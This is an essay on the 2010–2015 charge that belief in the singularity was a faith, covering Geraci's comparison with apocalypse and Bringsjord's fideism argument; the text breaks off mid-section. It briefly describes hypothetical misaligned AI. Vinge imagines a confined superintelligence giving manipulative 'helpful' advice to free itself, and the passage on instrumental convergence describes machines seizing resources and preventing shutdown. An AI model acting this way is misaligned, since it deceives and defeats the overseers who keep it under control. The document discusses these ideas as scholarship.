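# Charges that belief in the singularity and superintelligence was a faith or a religion, 2010–2015

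## The beliefs that were criticised and the terms of the criticism

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody had built one by 2010, but a few writers had argued for decades that somebody would. Most of them expected it to come through an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until they far surpass humans. Those who treat the explosion as an event in history call it the singularity. For some, the singularity also includes mind uploading (copying the workings of a brain into a computer, so that the person perhaps lives on there) and the end of death.

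Between 2010 and 2015, a number of philosophers, scholars of religion and technologists criticised belief in the singularity and superintelligence as a faith, a myth or a new version of old apocalyptic beliefs. How far this criticism succeeds depends on what the believers believed, which varied.

### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom

The idea of the intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one than people can, and its successor could do better again. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever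 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also held that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good, who believed the argument, joked in theological terms when he first made it, guessing that man would construct "the deus ex machina in his own image".

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, named the singularity in 1983 and brought the term into wider use ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty years, so he gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If he was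 wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

Vinge did not expect rescue. He thought human extinction was possible and suspected that there were worse outcomes. He also doubted that people could keep a superintelligent machine confined. He compared its position to being shut in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely think of advice that seemed helpful to them but would also set you free. He thought building rules into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it weaker than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour those.

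The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued from what he called the law of accelerating returns, according to which technology, like biological evolution before it, advances exponentially. He estimated that the twenty-first century would contain about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His singularity is both a runaway of machines and a merger of human thinking with technology. He also promised readers that "Our mortality will be in our own hands." People would live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. He dated the singularity to 2045, as the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* reported.

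Kurzweil called the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian" and devoted a chapter to both its promise and its perils. But he also used terms with religious overtones. He defined a "singularitarian" as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life, and he headed one section of the book "The Singularity as Transcendence". In the prologue, he described the religion of his upbringing as veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas.

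The emphasis moved to danger with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compared humans facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, with "little idea when the detonation will occur", a passage that The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes. He also warned that many of the book's points were "probably wrong" and that he had likely missed considerations that would overturn some or all of his conclusions. The blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) reproduces that admission. Prophets do not usually make such admissions, but making one does not show that his evidence was good.

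### Chalmers's argument in four lines

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought that academics had neglected the singularity and that its defenders had rarely argued for it rigorously. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he set out to state the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

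He begins with three levels. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. The argument then runs, in slightly altered wording:

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
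2. If AI exists, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers's time scales are generous. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three steps, which is again centuries, perhaps with one more added. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a decision to ban the research, or a lack of interest in doing it. Chalmers deliberately defined the word more narrowly than "anything that prevents a singularity", because the conclusion would otherwise be nearly empty. If no machine could design a machine better than itself, for example, the third premise would be false, but this would not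 count as a defeater.

For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so it does not matter whether the machine is conscious. He uses "singularity" to mean Good's process of machines improving machines, whether or not speed and intelligence ever become infinite. Some writers use the word more loosely, for any technological change so fast that nobody can predict its consequences, and others use it strictly, for a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers supports each premise with further arguments, and the conclusion depends on whether those are sound, but the four lines are enough to show that he is making a conditional forecast with a very wide range of dates.

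### Four claims

The writings of these five men contain four different beliefs, and critics often argued against one of them as if their criticism applied to all four.

The first belief is the explosion claim, that superintelligence will come. Chalmers held it but made few further claims. He declined to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad, and he gave no date. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

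The salvation claim is that superintelligence will rescue us from death, as Kurzweil hoped, or from extinction. A pessimist could agree with Good that human survival depends on an ultraintelligent machine, yet be sure that nobody will manage to build one, and so expect no rescue. It was much more common to expect great technical change without salvation. Glenn Zorpette took that view in *Waiting for the Rapture*, an introduction to a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that converging technologies would change people's lives but would not make them indefinitely long.

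Bostrom's comparison of humans to children playing with a bomb illustrates the danger claim, that superintelligence may destroy us. The children do not know when the bomb will go off, and the comparison includes no reward for them if it does not. Someone could even accept the danger claim while thinking superintelligence unlikely, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

The date claim, that superintelligence will come by a stated time, implies that it will come but does not require a belief in salvation, as Vinge's essay shows. A believer can also drop the date and keep the rest. In a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, predicted that the singularity would arrive by 2021. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing both the estimate and the extrapolation of hardware trends behind it. Yudkowsky still went on writing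 about the intelligence explosion. Of the forecasts that Chalmers lists, only Good's had passed its date by 2015. The critics of 2010 to 2015 could therefore point to one failed date, and otherwise had to attack the reasoning behind the forecasts.

### Fideism, apocalypse and eschatology

Fideism, from the Latin *fides* ("faith"), is the view that one may or should believe something on faith, without evidence or even against it. The entry *Fideism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's definition, an "exclusive or basic reliance upon faith alone" accompanied by a disparagement of reason. A fideist in this sense has a policy of relying on faith to arrive at truth, so someone who merely offers bad arguments for a belief is not a fideist. This distinction is important here because the people accused set out their arguments in numbered premises.

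The word "fideism" appears in French theology from 1854. About 25 years later, Catholic theologians who wanted to reunite faith and reason began using it to criticise traditionalists in their own church. Around the same time, two French Protestants, Eugène Ménégoz and Auguste Sabatier, seem to have arrived at the term independently and applied it to themselves. The pejorative use prevailed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "fideism" as mainly a term of abuse that reflects the commitments of the person using it at least as much as the position under attack.

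It is also hard to find anyone whom the label "fideist" clearly fits. The textbook case is Tertullian, a church father of the second and third centuries, remembered for saying that he believed because it was absurd. Modern scholars hold that he neither said nor meant this. Pascal argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but he still used reason to defend belief, weighing the possible gains and losses to show that it is the better bet. Kierkegaard wanted faith to go beyond the understanding, but denied that a believer could believe nonsense. William James permitted belief without proof only where the evidence cannot decide the matter and the choice is unavoidable, momentous and a live possibility for the person. The philosophers whom Kai Nielsen called "Wittgensteinian fideists" in 1967 generally regard the phrase as a caricature.

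A few recent philosophers accept the name "fideist". One of them, John Bishop, defends faith that goes beyond the evidence, under certain moral conditions, but not faith that goes against it. Anyone who calls belief in the singularity fideistic should likewise say whether believers go beyond the evidence or against it, since the second is a much more serious accusation.

In the study of religion, eschatology is teaching about the end of the world, judgement and the life to come. An apocalypse is a revelation that the present order will soon end and a transformed world will replace it. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, coined the phrase "Apocalyptic AI" for futurism that repeats this pattern.

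### False, unjustified, or religious in form

The critics made three kinds of complaint, and each needs a different kind of support. Some said the belief was false. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

Other critics said that believers lacked good reason for their belief, whether or not it was true. Kurzweil placed the singularity in 2045, when he expected a year's new hardware to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, finds it unclear why the great disruption should wait until then, since the developments he predicted for the early 2030s would already seem disruptive enough. This objection is to his reasoning for 2045, and the date could still be right. A forecast can also be reasonable and still fail. Chalmers observes that many failed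 forecasts in the history of AI were not obviously unreasonable when people made them.

The remaining complaint was that the belief is religious in form. The science journalist John Horgan, quoted in The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and attributed its appeal to an understandable yearning for transcendence. By itself, this is a description of the belief and a guess about why people hold it. A belief can be religious in form and still well supported, as with astronomers' prediction that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, which is also a story about the end of the world. To show that the belief is false or unjustified, a critic needs a further premise, and not every critic supplied one.

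### Before 2010

The comparison with religion was already familiar. The historian David Noble had argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Christian hopes of recovering a lost perfection had driven Western technology for centuries, and he counted artificial intelligence among the examples. The novelist Ken MacLeod supplied the joke that everyone repeated, "the rapture for nerds". (In the belief of some Protestants, the rapture is the moment when Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind.)

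Horgan, Nordmann and Zorpette wrote for the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum. In its announcement, carried by Nanowerk (2008), the magazine said that most of its invited authors were not on record as embracing or rejecting "singularity dogma". The word "dogma" suggests that the magazine already saw the belief as religious. By October the religious joke had become a book title, when Dooling (2008) asked in *Rapture for the Geeks* whether the geeks would inherit the earth. Criticism after 2010 was longer and more careful, and some of it addressed the believers' arguments directly.

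### The main texts, 2010–2015

- 2010: Robert Geraci, *Apocalyptic AI*, the fullest comparison with Jewish and Christian apocalypse.
- 2010: David Chalmers's article with the four-line argument, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.
- 2012: Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic*.
- 2012: Diane Proudfoot, *Software Immortals*, on digital immortality and faith.
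- 2012: Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators*, answering a symposium of 26 articles. Chalmers counts about seven of their authors as wholehearted sceptics, Selmer Bringsjord among them.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*.
- 2014: Jaron Lanier, *The Myth of AI*, by a computer scientist who had worked among the believers.
- 2015: comparisons with religion by two philosophers.

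## Scholars of religion compare AI futurism with Jewish and Christian apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, made the most detailed comparison between AI futurism and ancient apocalypse. In his article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, which were alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI. In his 2010 book of the same title, he split the first element into a divided view of the world and the alienation that goes with it. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (December 2010), he described how far these ideas had spread.

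The main authors he studied were Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. Moravec, who worked on mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) that computers would soon far surpass human minds and that people would copy themselves into machines. Kurzweil adopted these ideas and brought them to a much larger audience.

### The three elements, ancient and modern

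Geraci's ancient sources include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation. 4 Ezra, a Jewish text written about 100 CE, after the Romans had destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, is a good example of alienation. Its author could not understand why God let the wicked prosper. An angel tells his hero that this age is full of sadness and infirmities, and that God has made two worlds.

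Moravec complains that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. In *Mind Children* he called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Geraci reads this as a new version of the divided world, in which the body holds back a valuable mind. The likeness is real but loose, because anyone who wants change is unhappy with the present. Ezra's grievance is also moral, since good people suffer while their oppressors do well. Moravec sounds more like an engineer complaining that the brain has a small memory and a short service life.

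Apocalypse and AI futurism are closer in their descriptions of the new world. In Revelation, John sees a new heaven and a new earth without death, mourning or pain. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that the "dumb" matter of the universe would turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Moravec expected robots to spread through space and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". In each case a different kind of reality is certain to replace the old order, through God in Revelation and through evolution in Moravec and Kurzweil.

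The order of events is also similar. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that in Revelation Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. Moravec's future also has two stages. Machines first give people a "comfortable tribalism", a sort of Eden on earth, and later biological life gives way to the "Mind Fire", his name for intelligence spreading across the universe. Geraci and Robinson consider the Christian influence obvious. A temporary paradise followed by a final one is a more specific resemblance than a general hope for better times. But Moravec could have arrived at it by thinking about economics, since machines would presumably take over people's work before they surpassed people altogether.

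The best-known ancient passage on transformed bodies is in Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, where he promises that the dead will rise "imperishable" and that the living will change too. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". In 2005 he predicted that future people would exist as software and project bodies whenever they wanted them. He and Moravec also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them so closely that, in their view, the copy is as good as the original. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, credits Geraci with showing him how early this idea appears in Moravec's work. In a 1978 essay in the science-fiction magazine Analog, Moravec suggested that a machine society could store the information in human minds and genes and later rebuild "real live human beings" from it.

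2 Baruch, written at about the same time as 4 Ezra, has a similar account of resurrection. The earth first gives back the dead exactly as they were, so that the living can recognise them. The righteous then become like angels and stars, while the shapes of the wicked become worse than before. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, by contrast, nobody comes back for punishment.

### What Geraci's evidence was

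Geraci established these parallels by reading the books. To find out whether anybody cared about them, he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's old department. Many people there told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many of the older staff knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few of the graduate students had met the ideas in science fiction. Geraci concluded that Western robotics research for the most part "does not and cannot depend upon" these promises. This is a significant concession, because it means that people could build robots without Apocalyptic AI, whatever its role in American culture.

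He also surveyed robotics hobbyists, and 30 per cent of respondents had read at least one of the books. Websites including robots.net promoted the survey, so the respondents were self-selected, and those who had read the books may not have agreed with them.

Second Life, an online world where users move and talk through virtual bodies called avatars, provides better evidence of actual belief. Geraci found residents for whom Apocalyptic AI was a worldview that gave meaning to what they did there, and many who already wanted to live in such a place forever. According to Prisco, Geraci attended a seminar there on transhumanism and religion in 2007 and many related events over the next two years. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits on human lifespan and ability.) Geraci also watched the founding in 2008 of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make uploading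 possible and proposed a new religion based on science. The founders themselves used the word "religion", so the label does not depend on a scholar's interpretation.

Geraci looked to official documents for evidence of AI futurism's influence on government. The United States National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored conferences on improving human performance through technology. One of the organisers, William Sims Bainbridge, was both a programme director at the foundation and a founder of the Order of Cosmic Engineers. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of nanotechnology funding. In 2007 its Joint Economic Committee published a report on nanotechnology that cited him and discussed the singularity. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA campus with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

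Some of Geraci's evidence for the movement's growing significance shows attention to it more than belief in it. He cites the 2008 singularity issue of IEEE Spectrum, although he acknowledges that most of its contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible.

Geraci argues that Japan's different religious background produced a different story about robots, in which they are welcome companions in this world and nobody has to leave his or her body. Shinto, the indigenous Japanese religion, finds sacred power (*kami*) in trees and rocks and also in manufactured things. When factories brought in their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written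 that robots have the Buddha-nature, but he has also denied that anyone can be sure they will ever be conscious.

### Likeness, descent and influence

Geraci uses this material to make three claims, which need different evidence. One is that Apocalyptic AI has the same structure as ancient apocalypse. He shows this well for Moravec and Kurzweil. But all three elements belong to what these writers hope for, so the likeness is mostly in the salvation claim. The date claim is somewhat alike too, because both ancient and modern writers thought the change was near. Chalmers's four-line argument for superintelligence includes no contempt for the body, no heaven and no new bodies, so someone who accepted only that argument would not fit Geraci's description at all.

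In the Zygon article, Geraci also calls belief in transcendent computers and uploading "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", and in the book he says that Apocalyptic AI "directly borrows" its worldview from apocalyptic Judaism and Christianity. Ideally, he would support this by tracing how the ideas reached roboticists, but he mostly relies on the general culture and on histories such as David Noble's that find Christian hopes behind Western technology. The influences on Moravec that he names in a later essay are Arthur C. Clarke and other science-fiction authors. These writers may have picked up religious themes, but that would also need evidence.

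The sociologist Hughes offers a rival explanation in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*. He traces transhumanism to "ancient and transcultural aspirations" that religions and magical medicine expressed before science did. Most people do not want to die, so two groups might develop similar hopes without either borrowing from the other.

The Japanese case is Geraci's best reply to this. If Apocalyptic AI came simply from the fear of death, it ought to appeal to Japanese roboticists as much as to American ones. But the blessing of factory robots by priests is little evidence of whether Japanese people would like to upload their minds, and Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. Geraci calls the work on Japan "tentative first steps" that need much more data. He also admits that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload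 minds from a study of ancient Christianity. He has not proved that Apocalyptic AI descends from Jewish and Christian apocalypse, though it is plausible given how familiar these stories are in the West.

Geraci also thinks that the religious themes give the books cultural authority and help attract money to research. Contacts between Kurzweil's circle and government are documented, but their effect is harder to establish. Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. But Congress had other reasons to fund a promising industrial technology, and Geraci does not separate their effect from Kurzweil's. He also does not show that Congress was persuaded by the religious part of Kurzweil's message, which also promised better medicine and cheaper manufacturing.

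These claims could all be true even if superintelligence does come, and a reader could accept Geraci's whole account and still believe that Kurzweil was right. Geraci wrote in 2010 that the promises shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible", and that their advocates would affect policy even if no singularity ever occurred.

Geraci was less neutral later, in *Engineering Prophecies*, an essay from about 2018. He says that the parallels with religion "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies", because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He allows that Kurzweil's charts of measured progress are at least more promising than somebody's dream about the end of the world. He also objects that extrapolation cannot foresee surprises, that exponential growth cannot go on for long, and that materials and bandwidth are limited. These other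 objections do not depend on the comparison with Revelation, since they would be just as strong against a technical forecast that used no religious language.

### Did he pick the likenesses?

Anyone who looks for similarities between two large bodies of writing can find some. But Geraci took his elements from the ancient texts and from scholarship on them, and did not simply make up a list to suit Kurzweil. He also reports that his modern authors disagree on some points. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

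But these elements are very general. A communist of the 1930s also felt alienated from the present order and expected a new world with a new kind of human being. The comparison with communism is reasonable because Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, names two British communist scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, among the main inspirations for transhumanism. If the scheme fits so many movements, fitting it is weak evidence of any special connection with Jewish and Christian apocalypse. Raising the dead is a much less common ambition, and a better reason to take the comparison with apocalypse seriously.

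Prisco, a transhumanist whose own essays Geraci discusses, objected more specifically to the charge of dualism. He accepted the religious label, and had privately thought transhumanism "a powerful new religion" when he first joined a transhumanist mailing list in the late 1990s. But in his view, bodies and brains are good machines, although engineers will eventually be able to build better ones. He wrote that transhumanists "don't hate our biological bodies". If that is typical, the first of Geraci's elements describes Moravec better than it describes the movement. Geraci could answer that anyone who wants to move a mind into a better machine already treats the body as replaceable. But replacing something is different from despising it, and the ancient texts do not describe this world as good but improvable.

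A larger difference is the absence of God. An article in The New Atlantis objected that biblical religion is at root about a God who created the world, acts in it and expects people to behave in certain ways, and that transhumanism is about none of these things. It also lacks the judgement found in the passage from 2 Baruch. Geraci knows that the writers he studies mostly reject God, and in his account evolution takes God's place. Evolution can still move history forward, but the moral element is lost because evolution does not save people according to what they deserve. Prisco quotes a passage in which Geraci calls the promises of Apocalyptic AI "almost identical" to those of the Jewish and Christian traditions. Given these differences, "similar in several striking ways" would be more accurate.

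Ali (2019) faulted Geraci for ignoring race and colonialism in the modern half of his comparison. Geraci and Robinson responded by calling this a "powerful remonstrance" over the limits of his analysis.

### Kurzweil beside a preacher of the Rapture

Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, paid more attention to the differences. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner 2012) compared Kurzweil with a more recent figure, the American evangelical Hal Lindsey. Lindsey's book *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole C. Carlson, presented the Bible as a detailed timetable of coming events. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus says that "this generation" will not pass away until everything he has described takes place. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the rebirth of Israel in 1948, and concluded that the end could come within forty years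 or so of that date.

| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that it has begun | Israel's rebirth and crises in the Middle East | Ever faster progress in technology |
| Stages | Rapture, seven years of tribulation, a thousand years of Christ's rule, new heaven and earth | Uploading, singularity, intelligence filling nearby matter and then the universe |
| What causes it | God | Human technology, then superhuman intelligence |
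| What people do | Accept Jesus or refuse | Build the machines that start it |
| Role of technology | Mostly makes things worse | Decisive |

Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect great changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Both also expect the physical universe to change. Lindsey thought that Christ would loose the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together, and Kurzweil thinks that intelligence will reorganise matter so that it computes.

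One of the parallels, with the Rapture, is weak. Kurzweil mentions a speculation by the futurist John Smart that advanced civilisations create new universes and leave this one, and Cole-Turner says this brings the Rapture to mind. But Kurzweil offers it only as one possibility. In Smart's speculation, whole civilisations also leave by their own efforts, whereas in Lindsey's account Christ comes for the believers and leaves everyone else to the tribulation.

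Cole-Turner sees the main difference in the part humans play. In Lindsey's account they are almost spectators, while in Kurzweil's they start the process with their own inventions. Even this is a matter of degree, because Kurzweil's humans also lose control once the machines are intelligent enough. Another difference is that Lindsey's God is there from the beginning, while Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears only at the end.

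Kurzweil is closer in mood to gentler evangelicals such as Rob Bell, the author of *Love Wins*. Cole-Turner thinks the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey, who described a world of warring powers, is Vinge, who thought the coming intelligence might or might not be kind.

Cole-Turner also describes how believers respond when a predicted date passes. The first Christians expected all the dead to rise within a few decades. When this did not happen, they kept the faith and revised the details. Lindsey's forty-year period ended in 1988, and many later evangelicals preferred not to give dates. Yudkowsky seems to fit this pattern because he dropped his date and kept the belief, though a sensible forecaster would do the same if only the date was badly argued. Cole-Turner says it remains to be seen whether Kurzweil is right.

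Lindsey and Kurzweil also give different grounds for their predictions. Lindsey argues that the prophets were right about Jesus and should therefore be trusted about the end of the world. Kurzweil extrapolates from the past growth of technology, and critics don't need to interpret scripture to check whether that growth happened or to ask why it should continue.

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Judaism at Arizona State University, writing in the same issue of Zygon, was more critical of the movement as a whole. She called transhumanism a secularist faith that turns religious themes into secular ones and expects technology to save people. She thought its view of freedom was contradictory, because transhumanists tell people to take charge of their own evolution but imagine a future controlled by their machines. She also complained that work on human enhancement takes resources from better causes.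 These objections would be worth making even if all of Kurzweil's predictions came true. However, her criteria for religion, which include the pursuit of perfection and a wish to eliminate poverty and sickness, are broad enough that many political parties would meet them.

### Writers who expect no heaven

Geraci's scheme fits Kurzweil because Kurzweil promises so much. It is harder to apply to people who think that superintelligence will kill everyone and that nothing good will come afterwards. Thelot (2026) drew on Geraci's work in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay about such people, whom Thelot calls "doomers".

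Thelot finds six stages in most stories of a violent end followed by a golden age: a soiled present, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a threat to humanity's existence, a rescue by a higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, people have flawed bodies and hear that technology will free them. Mass unemployment and upheaval follow, and then a superintelligence that does not share human values threatens to wipe out humanity. A brilliant researcher works out how to give it the right values, and everyone enjoys an age of abundance and digital life.

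This is a good summary of a story, but doomers need not believe it. The soiled present, the promise of freedom from the body and the final utopia all come from the optimists. Thelot's outline of the doomer scenario ends when the machine outwits humanity, gains enormous power and destroys us all. Thelot also says that in both narratives the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise", but people who warn about extinction generally want to prevent it.

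The three elements hardly apply to the pure pessimist, who need not feel alienated from bodily life and may be warning people precisely because ordinary life is worth keeping. The universe may well change beyond recognition. In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips uses up the earth's resources, including the people. But that universe would not be heavenly, and no one would survive to live in it with a purified body.

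The doomers' warnings still resemble disaster stories in general, in which a power greater than ours is coming, the old world will end, and a few people say they can see it. Warnings about nuclear war fit this pattern, as do warnings about asteroids, which Thelot uses to illustrate it. A warning can fit the pattern and still be true, since some asteroids do hit the earth. Geraci and Robinson note that an apocalypse is properly a text about divine revelation, but that the word is popularly used for any end of the world, including one by nuclear war or ecological collapse. The doomers are apocalyptic in the popular sense, whereas Geraci drew his three elements from the older one.

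In Thelot's defence, few doomers expect only extinction. The magazine Arc recounts that the young Yudkowsky at first sided with the machines and hoped that they would fill the stars "with fun and wonder". Someone who believes that superintelligence could bring either paradise or extinction does envision a heavenly new world, so Geraci's scheme fits that half of the belief. Geraci and Robinson report that Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hopeful and the despairing visions of AI, which could link the two halves. She may be right, but anxiety about AI would not show that its dangers are imaginary.

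Thelot draws a practical conclusion that Geraci did not draw in 2010. Because the AI apocalypse is "no different" from earlier ones, Thelot says, policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and the warnings are mainly interesting for the old, repressed fears behind them. This treats a description of the danger claim as if it were a refutation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Thelot describes the paperclip machine and its tricks but never says where this reasoning goes wrong. The advice to policymakers therefore depends entirely on the resemblance to older prophecies, and most of the resemblance found in the doomers' case came from the optimists' half of the story.

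## The 2012 argument that belief in the singularity is faith without evidence

Geraci compared the hopes of AI futurists with those of ancient apocalyptic writers, but in 2010 he left open whether the futurists were right. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and his co-authors concluded in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that the futurists had no good reasons for their belief and were therefore relying on faith (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012).

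Bringsjord and Bringsjord had used harsher words in a 2011 abstract with the same title. They defined fideists as people who think one ought to believe "despite having no evidence", or even because the evidence is against the belief, and said that nobody should take belief in the singularity seriously except as "a religious view of the lowest order". In the 2012 chapter, they dropped the insult and changed "no evidence" to "little or no evidence". The second change matters more, because many reasonable opinions about the future rest on a little evidence.

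### The belief they examined

Bringsjord and colleagues use "the singularity" to mean only the arrival on Earth, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people, and they leave out uploading. They are therefore criticizing the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen by some loose date, and their conclusion has no bearing on whether superintelligence would save or destroy us.

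They consider a century very generous, since Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had all named dates no later than 2030. They find Chalmers's "centuries" too long because they want to keep to the foreseeable future. Oddly, they then test Chalmers's argument, restated without his time scales and the phrase "absent defeaters". They call this argument valid, and it is if the conclusion is only that superintelligence will come some day. But it does not show that superintelligence will come within a century, which is the belief they set out to examine. Chalmers thought human-level AI by 2100 only somewhat more likely than not, so he isn't committed to that belief.

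### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

The chapter classes the singularity as an event that is "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed". An event is weighty if rational people would significantly change their beliefs and behaviour on learning that it had happened or was coming. It is unseen if it involves beings that are so far invisible, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future.

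Bringsjord and colleagues take Christian miracles such as the Resurrection and the virgin birth as their model cases. They quote the New Testament letter to the Hebrews, which describes faith as being sure of what we hope for and certain of what we do not see. They say they do not consider the singularity supernatural, only similar to the miracles in these three respects.

The similarity does not count against belief in the singularity. The paper's examples of temporally removed events include the First World War, the death of Hitler and the collapse of much of California into the Pacific after an earthquake. Historians and geologists routinely study events distant in time, some of which are also weighty and unseen. The class contains well-supported beliefs as well as foolish ones, so the argument depends on the next test.

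### Grades of evidence and three norms

They use a scale for that test from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which grades how strongly a person's evidence supports a proposition. Their version has nine grades. The middle grade is "counterbalanced", for propositions on which a rational person would not bet either way. The four grades above it are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain, and four negative grades mirror them below. It is certain that 1 = 1. If you are healthy and looking at a cup in front of you, it is evident rather than certain that the cup is there, because you could conceivably be hallucinating.

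They then describe three norms for believing in weighty, unseen and temporally removed events.

- Rationalism requires a deductive argument in which every inference is formally valid and every premise is at least probable.
- Empiricism requires direct sense perception of the being or event, to which the believer may add a valid deductive argument.
- Fideism is the view that one ought to believe despite having little or no evidence. In terms of arguments, this means that every argument for the belief has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

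Bringsjord and colleagues say that each norm has a strong, a moderate and a weak form, but they spell these out only for rationalism. Strong rationalists demand a proof from premises that are all certain. Moderate rationalists accept premises that are all at least evident, and weak rationalists accept premises that are merely probable. Bringsjord and colleagues call themselves strong rationalists. As an example of the weak form, they cite the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argued only that God's existence is more probable than not.

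Fideists also range from the "bravest," who believe contradictions, as the authors think Kierkegaard recommended, to the most "timid," who rely on an argument with one or more counterbalanced premises. Even the timid engage in wishful thinking, according to the chapter, because an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise.

The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Any basis for believing in a weighty, unseen and temporally removed event is rationalist, empiricist or fideist.
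2. The singularity is such an event.
3. The main argument for the singularity does not meet the rationalist standard, even in its weak form.
4. Nor does belief in the singularity meet the empiricist standard.
5. So people who believe in the singularity are fideists.

They support the third step with objections to Chalmers's premises and with the poor performance of machines in 2012. Even if those objections succeed, the conclusion still depends on the first step, that there are only three options.

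### Where probability fits

Forecasters cannot use the empiricist option, because nobody can perceive a future event. The fourth step would be just as true of an eclipse due in 2090. Every forecaster must therefore qualify as a rationalist or count as a fideist.

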